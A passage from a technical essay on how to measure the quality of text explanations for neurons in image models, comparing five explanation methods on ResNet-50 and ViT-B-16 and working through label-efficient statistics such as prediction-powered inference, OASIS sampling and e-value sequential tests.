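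The CVPR baseline of $90,000 is $90 per explanation, enough for 22,500 ratings instead of 540. The study cost about 280 times less than complete labelling would have, but complete labelling by the same workers would not give the true correlation either. Oikarinen and colleagues gave a third estimate on a 2025 workshop poster, a saving of about 60 times, from $45,000 to $800. The size of the saving depends on the target accuracy and the assumed noise.

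The expected errors come from the small tests with real raters. They rose between the versions even though the second design cost three times as much. The first test had only five neurons, all with unambiguous concepts, so its error estimate of 12% to 16% was probably too low. An error of 20% would typically move a correlation of 0.20 to 0.16 or 0.24, so a single score from this study cannot distinguish between two explanations of similar quality. Averages over 100 neurons are more reliable, to the extent that the errors are random.

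Three raters per image was among the best choices at this price. With less money, fewer raters and more images worked better, and with more money, it was worth adding raters. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, however, argues that the usual one to five raters per item often miss natural disagreement, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds even five to ten insufficient for many common metrics. Both concern data in which disagreement is informative. Each label contributes only one of the 180 terms summed in the correlation, so a noisy label does less harm. But raters also disagree when an explanation is vague, and the Bayesian method treats all such disagreement as error.

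### Five methods on two models

Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose concepts from a fixed list. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write free-form descriptions, mainly from the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Each method could use only one concept per neuron. The table gives the average correlation over 100 neurons and its standard error.

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
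|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |
| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

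Linear Explanations had the highest average in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method fitted to the whole range of activations. They suspect the language-model methods scored lower because descriptions based on the strongest activations are too specific, and because their quality varies more from neuron to neuron.

Rater errors could also have contributed to the low scores of specific descriptions, because they can by themselves make a narrow explanation score lower than a broader one. With three raters, a 23% error rate and the uniform prior, an ideal unit for a concept in 1% of images would have a measured correlation of about 0.35, and one for a concept in 0.1% of images would have about 0.12, although both explanations are perfect. The rarer concept scores lower because it has fewer correct labels but nearly the same number of false ones.

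Nearly every neuron in ResNet-50 scored low. One, for example, activated on both trains and invertebrates. Several neurons in ViT-B-16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to activate only on ibexes and mountain goats. The absolute values call for caution because changing only the prior raised the average for Linear Explanations on ViT-B-16 from 0.102 to 0.245.

### SigLIP as sampler and as prior

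SigLIP has two roles in this study, and its mistakes have different consequences in each. Suppose it gives a picture of a snake a 90% chance of containing a lizard. When SigLIP only chooses the images, raters see the picture more often than necessary, but the picture gets a smaller weight and its label comes from the raters. The mistake wastes some labels and makes the estimate less precise.

When SigLIP also sets the prior, the mistake gets into the label. If all three raters say there is no lizard, the label is still 0.19. If one of them wrongly says yes, the label is 0.73. Paying for more images does not remove this bias, but more raters per image would reduce it.

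As in the automated comparison, using SigLIP for the prior could favour Linear Explanations, because the tested version also used SigLIP to choose its concepts. The prior came from a smaller SigLIP model than the one used for the explanations, but models of the same family probably share some errors.

Under the uniform prior, which keeps SigLIP's predictions from influencing the labels, Linear Explanations still came first on both models, but its lead was much smaller. On ViT-B-16, it beat CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 with the SigLIP prior and by only 0.008 without it. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either model (the reported p-values were 0.43 on ViT-B-16 and 0.06 on ResNet-50), but its leads over the other three methods were. Some of the p-values don't match the printed averages and standard errors (for INVERT on ViT-B-16, these give about 0.04 instead of 0.004),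 but recalculating them doesn't make the lead over CLIP-Dissect significant. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect explained the same neurons, so a test comparing them neuron by neuron might have been more sensitive.

Linear Explanations again ranked first when SigLIP 2 replaced SigLIP as the prior. This is weak evidence that the result doesn't depend on SigLIP, because SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are closely related. Testing the version of Linear Explanations fitted to ImageNet's human labels would have been a better check. That version had scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA in the automated comparison on both of the models being explained, but the crowdsourced study included only the SigLIP version.

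Another experiment supports the ranking without using raters or SigLIP's labels as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues took classes from other datasets and, for each one, chose the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name. They then measured how well that neuron's activations separated images of the class from the rest.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
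|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

The values are average AUCs. Linear Explanations scored highest on all three datasets, but on Places365, a set of scene images, it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001.

### Can SigLIP replace the raters?

In the first version of the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues noted that the methods ranked in nearly the same order whether SigLIP or people scored them, and took this as evidence that SigLIP scoring is reliable. In the CVPR results, the agreement between the two rankings depends on the prior.

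| Scoring | Order on ResNet-50 | Order on ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP alone | Linear, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA | Linear, CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect |
| Raters, SigLIP prior | Linear, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA | Linear, CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect |
| Raters, uniform prior | Linear, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA | Linear, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA |

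On ViT-B-16, the ranking with the SigLIP prior is identical to SigLIP's own. With a uniform prior, MAIA drops from third place to last, so the perfect agreement is at least partly due to SigLIP appearing on both sides of the comparison. The first two places stay the same, but the differences among the other three methods are too small to rank them reliably. Because SigLIP's scores also determined which methods the raters evaluated, the study can't show whether people would have preferred a method that SigLIP scored poorly.

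SigLIP estimated individual correlations surprisingly well. In the test with ten neurons, it was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation with the uniform prior, which would cost $3.20, or about 100 ratings combined with the SigLIP prior, which would cost $0.40. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that SigLIP alone is best for budgets below about 100 ratings, raters combined with the SigLIP prior are best between 100 and 1,000, and raters with a uniform prior are best above that.

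The main study bought 540 ratings per explanation. By this estimate, its results with the uniform prior were less accurate than SigLIP's own scores. But the ten test neurons had ImageNet concepts chosen to be fairly unambiguous. The estimate may not hold for neurons such as the 217 in ResNet-50 whose best-matching concepts SigLIP could barely detect.

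## A few trusted labels used to correct many cheap ones

In the crowdsourced study, SigLIP's predictions could influence the final labels. Another approach is to have a model label every input and people check some of its labels, then use those checks to estimate the model's error.

The earlier labelling model finds all 300 lizards but has a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 797 images, only 300 of them correctly, so the estimated concept rate is 1.59% instead of 0.60%. The people who check its labels must be accurate enough that their own errors hardly matter, which rules out single ratings from Mechanical Turk.

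### The cheap average plus its average error

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in the journal *Science* in 2023. It corrects an average of cheap labels with a random sample of trusted ones:

Estimate = average cheap label on all inputs + average of (trusted label − cheap label) on the checked inputs

Suppose people check 500 images drawn uniformly. A typical sample contains three lizards, all flagged by the model, and five images that it flagged wrongly. In this sample, the model overstates the concept rate by 5 / 500, or 1.00 percentage point, so the corrected rate is 1.59% − 1.00% = 0.59%.

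The correction is right on average even for a very bad labeller, because the checked images are a fair sample of the whole dataset. A bad labeller only makes the estimate vary more. The researcher already knows the model's average on all 50,000 images, so the uncertainty comes entirely from the n checked ones:

Standard error = √(variance of (trusted − cheap) / n)

(To estimate the rate in a wider population of images, one would add the variance of the cheap labels, divided by N, under the square root.) Here the difference is −1 for the falsely flagged images, about 1% of the total, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.0098. With 500 checked images, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, which is large relative to the concept rate of 0.60%. About 13% of such samples contain eight or more false flags, which makes the estimated concept rate negative.

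The 500 trusted labels alone would give a smaller standard error, 0.35 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) acknowledge in *PPI++* that the original method has this weakness when predictions are inaccurate. With yes-or-no labels for a rare concept, plain PPI helps only if the labeller makes fewer mistakes than there are inputs with the concept. This model makes 497 mistakes, but there are only 300 lizards.

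PPI++ fixes this with a weight λ:

Estimate = average trusted label on the checked inputs + λ × (average cheap label on all inputs − average cheap label on the checked inputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value here is the covariance of the two kinds of label divided by the variance of the cheap ones, which is 0.38. This equals the share of flags that are correct, 300 / 797, so each flag counts as 0.38 of a lizard.

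| Method | Standard error with 500 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.06 points |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0.35 points | 16,600 |
| Plain PPI | 0.44 points | 27,300 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.38 | 0.27 points | 10,400 |

PPI++ reduces the number of labels by more than a third, to 10,400, but that is still far too many for one explanation. Its guarantees hold only for large samples, and researchers have to estimate λ from the checked images. About 5% of samples of 500 images contain no lizards, and in those samples the estimated λ and the estimated concept rate are both 0.

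### Checking the flagged images first

Of the 500 uniformly drawn images, about 492 are images that the model didn't flag. It is more efficient to sample the flagged images separately. If people check 200 of the 797 and find 75 lizards, the estimated total is

797 × 75 / 200 = 299

The standard error is about 27 lizards, which gives a concept rate of 0.60% ± 0.055 points. It would take about 20,000 uniformly drawn trusted labels to reach the same standard error with trusted labels alone. Checking all 797 flagged images would remove the sampling error. But this estimate is correct only if the model missed no lizards.

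### F1 needs two estimates

PPI corrects averages over inputs, but F1 is not such an average. A single image has no F1, so there is no per-image error to add back. Computing F1 on the checked images alone doesn't work either, because in about 41% of uniform samples of 500 images, no image has both a lizard and an activation, which makes F1 zero or undefined.

But F1 is a ratio of two averages:

F1 = average of (active × concept) / average of ½ × (active + concept)

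For the lizard unit, the ratio is 0.0018 / 0.0040 = 0.45. A researcher can estimate the numerator and denominator separately, correct each, and then divide. The same approach works for correlation, using the concept rate and the average product of activation and label.

The ratio can still be slightly biased even when the estimates of its numerator and denominator are unbiased. Suppose the estimated number of lizards is equally likely to be 200 or 400. F1 would then be 0.60 or 0.36, which averages to 0.48 instead of the correct 0.45. This bias shrinks as the sample grows.

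The numerator is easy to get exactly, because it only requires labelling the 100 active images. These include 90 of the flagged images, which leaves 707 that are flagged but inactive. Checking 200 of those would give about 210 lizards, with a standard error of 23. The result is

F1 = 2 × 90 / (100 + 90 + 210) = 0.45

with a standard error of about 0.03, from 300 trusted labels.

### Lizards the model missed

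If the model missed any inactive lizards, they belong in the denominator of F1 but not in the numerator. Apart from sampling error, the F1 from the flagged images is therefore an upper limit, so a low value can show that an explanation is bad, but a high value can't show that it is good.

People can look for missed lizards by checking a random sample of the 49,203 unflagged images. Suppose they check 300 and find no lizards. If a share s of the unflagged images had lizards, the chance of this result would be (1 − s)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% only if s is above about 1%. So at 95% confidence, there could still be about 490 missed lizards. With 490 more lizards, F1 would be 0.20 instead of 0.45.

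A useful approximation for the number of labels, provided that none of them turns out to be a lizard, is

Labels needed ≈ 3 × unflagged images / missed lizards to rule out

Showing that the model missed fewer than 30 lizards takes about 4,900 labels. Thirty misses would lower F1 only to 0.42, so this bound would be precise enough for most purposes. But even if the model missed just five, there would be a 41% chance that the sample included at least one of them, and the researcher would then need more labels to reach the same bound.

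The Mechanical Turk workers labeled about one image per second, so 4,900 labels would take 82 minutes. That is feasible for one explanation, but 2,048 explanations would take almost 2,800 hours. The checkers' false positives would also distort the result, but rechecking every reported lizard would remove most of them.

A better labelling model doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to check for missed lizards. False positives are all among the flagged images, and there are fewer of them to check as the model improves. But missed lizards could be anywhere in the rest of the dataset, so confirming that a model misses none takes as many labels as it would for a model that misses a few. Rarer concepts need more labels, because ruling out misses equal to 10% of the true total takes roughly 30 divided by the fraction of images that contain the concept. That is 5,000 labels for the lizards and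 30,000 for a single ImageNet class.

Lowering the model's cut-off has limited benefit. If the model flags 3,000 images instead of 797, it probably misses fewer lizards, but only a tenth of the flags are correct, and checking 200 of them gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.055. Even if a check of 300 unflagged images finds no lizards, the model could still have missed about 470.

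The active images provide another check without more human labelling. People labelled all 100 without relying on the model and found 90 lizards. If the model also flagged all 90, its miss rate on such lizards is below about 3.3% at 95% confidence. If that rate also held for inactive lizards, the model would have missed at most about seven of them. But inactive lizards may be harder to recognise. For example, if a unit activates on typical green lizards, the inactive images will include the camouflaged and half-hidden ones, which a model is most likely to miss.

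### Letting earlier labels guide the next ones

So far the researcher has chosen by hand how many labels each group gets. *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) instead derives a sampling distribution that minimises the variance of an F1 estimate for a fixed number of labels. The sampling rule in the crowdsourced study serves the same purpose for correlation.

*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents OASIS, an algorithm that applies such a rule step by step. It was designed for entity resolution, which means finding records in two databases that describe the same thing. Software predicts which pairs match, true matches are rare, and people have to verify them. To score an explanation this way, one would replace the software's prediction with the unit's activity and the verified match with the concept label.

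Let π be the probability that an image contains the concept, and F the current estimate of F1. The rule draws images in proportion to

Inactive image: ½ × F × √π

Active image: √(¼ × F² × (1 − π) + (1 − F)² × π)

Since neither π nor F is known in advance, OASIS estimates them as it goes:

1. Sort the inputs into groups by a cheap score, such as SigLIP's. Marchant and Rubinstein found that 30 to 60 groups usually worked well.
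2. Use the average score in each group as a first guess for π.
3. Draw a group, then a random input from it, and ask a person for the label.
4. Update π for that group and the estimate of F1, recalculate the drawing probabilities, and repeat from the third step.

As in other importance sampling, each label is weighted to correct for some images being more likely to be drawn than others. The table applies the rule to the lizard unit, using four groups. The last column is for a researcher who believes that one in 10,000 unflagged images contains a lizard, which would be about five missed lizards in total.

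| Images | Number | Share of labels if π is 0 for unflagged images | Share if π is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, flagged | 90 | 36% | 20% |
| Active, not flagged | 10 | 2% | 1% |
| Inactive, flagged | 707 | 63% | 35% |
| Inactive, not flagged | 49,193 | 0% | 44% |

The rule uses the square root of π, so even a tiny chance of a missed lizard in each image sends nearly half of the labels to the unflagged images. If the researcher assumes there are no missed lizards, none of the labels go to those images, so the assumption is never tested. Marchant and Rubinstein therefore mix in some uniform sampling, which gives every input a chance of being drawn. They prove that the estimate then converges to the correct value, but the proof doesn't show how close it is after 300 labels. As in the crowdsourced study, the labelers' mistakes remain in the result.

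In Marchant and Rubinstein's experiments, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than other methods to reach the same accuracy. The largest saving was on data with more than 3,000 non-matches per match. Lizards are less rare, at one in 167 images. The saving also depends on how well the cheap score separates matches from non-matches, and Marchant and Rubinstein warn that sampling with badly chosen probabilities can be worse than sampling uniformly. OASIS would therefore probably save few labels for concepts that SigLIP barely recognises.

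Both approaches are established for other tasks. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), for example, cites papers from 2025 and 2026 that combine PPI with actively chosen labels to evaluate AI models. No published study seems to have used PPI or OASIS to score explanations of units, so the savings calculated here are untested.

### Stopping early

A researcher who plans to label 100 active images may see after ten that an explanation is wrong. But checking an ordinary confidence interval after every label and stopping once the result looks convincing leads to too many false conclusions, because each check is another chance to be misled.

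Sequential tests based on e-values allow this kind of stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true and the bettor starts with a stake of 1, the chance that the winnings ever reach 1 / α is at most α. A researcher who stops when the winnings reach 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same threshold for audits in which the auditor can choose test inputs based on earlier results.

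Take the hypothesis that an explanation's recall is at least 0.50. The researcher draws active images at random and multiplies the winnings by 1.8 for each image without the concept and by 0.2 for each image with it. At a recall of exactly 0.50, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. Six images in a row without the concept give

1.8⁶ = 34

which is above 20, so the researcher can reject the hypothesis after six labels. If one image did contain the concept, it would take nine. An explanation with a true recall of 0.05 would fail after the first six labels 74% of the time. Because low recall already limits F1, this would be a cheap way to discard poor explanations before anyone searches for missed concepts.

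Early stopping doesn't help with that search. Suppose we want to reject the hypothesis that the model missed at least 30 lizards. The most aggressive bet multiplies the winnings by 1 / (1 − 30 / 49,203) for each image without a lizard, so the winnings take about 4,900 images to reach 20, the same number as a fixed sample needs. A single lizard would reduce them to zero. More cautious bets keep some winnings after a lizard but take longer.

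A test that allows stopping at any moment can also be less powerful than one with a fixed schedule of checks, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). Under the simplest formulas in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), 184 labels give a 95% interval for recall of ±0.10 if the researcher fixed the sample size in advance, and ±0.20 if the interval has to remain valid at every possible stopping point. These formulas ignore the variance of the data, which makes them useless for rare concepts. To estimate a concept rate within 0.06 percentage points, even the fixed-size formula requires 5.1 million labels, about 100 times the size of the dataset.

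Asiaee also gives a betting version that adapts to the variance and was 10 to 30 times more efficient in his experiments. It works with adaptive sampling as long as a fixed share of the draws comes from the original distribution, which keeps any weight from becoming too large. His experiments measured the effects of interventions inside networks, such as swapping activations between two runs, and did not involve text explanations.

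Sequential tests have also reached SAE features. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 paper, tests whether a feature is causally necessary for a task by running the model with and without it. Each pair of runs updates the feature's e-value. To limit the share of false discoveries among many candidates, he uses a procedure called e-BH, which accepts the k features with the highest e-values if each is at least

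Number of candidates / (α × k)

On a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives something, Khera's test accepted six of 89 candidate features at α = 0.05. The threshold for accepting six features is 89 / (0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) had proposed selecting SAE features with Model-X knockoffs, but that method accepted none on the same data. The correct answer is unknown for real features, but on an artificial task where it was known, Khera's test made no false discoveries in ten runs.

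Khera's test needs no concept labels because it measures the effect of removing a feature, not whether an explanation correctly describes what activates it. A feature could therefore pass with a completely wrong explanation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe the test as "ablation-only validation". Nobody seems to have tested explanations sequentially against concept labels, although the recall test above would need only a list of active images and someone to label them one at a time.
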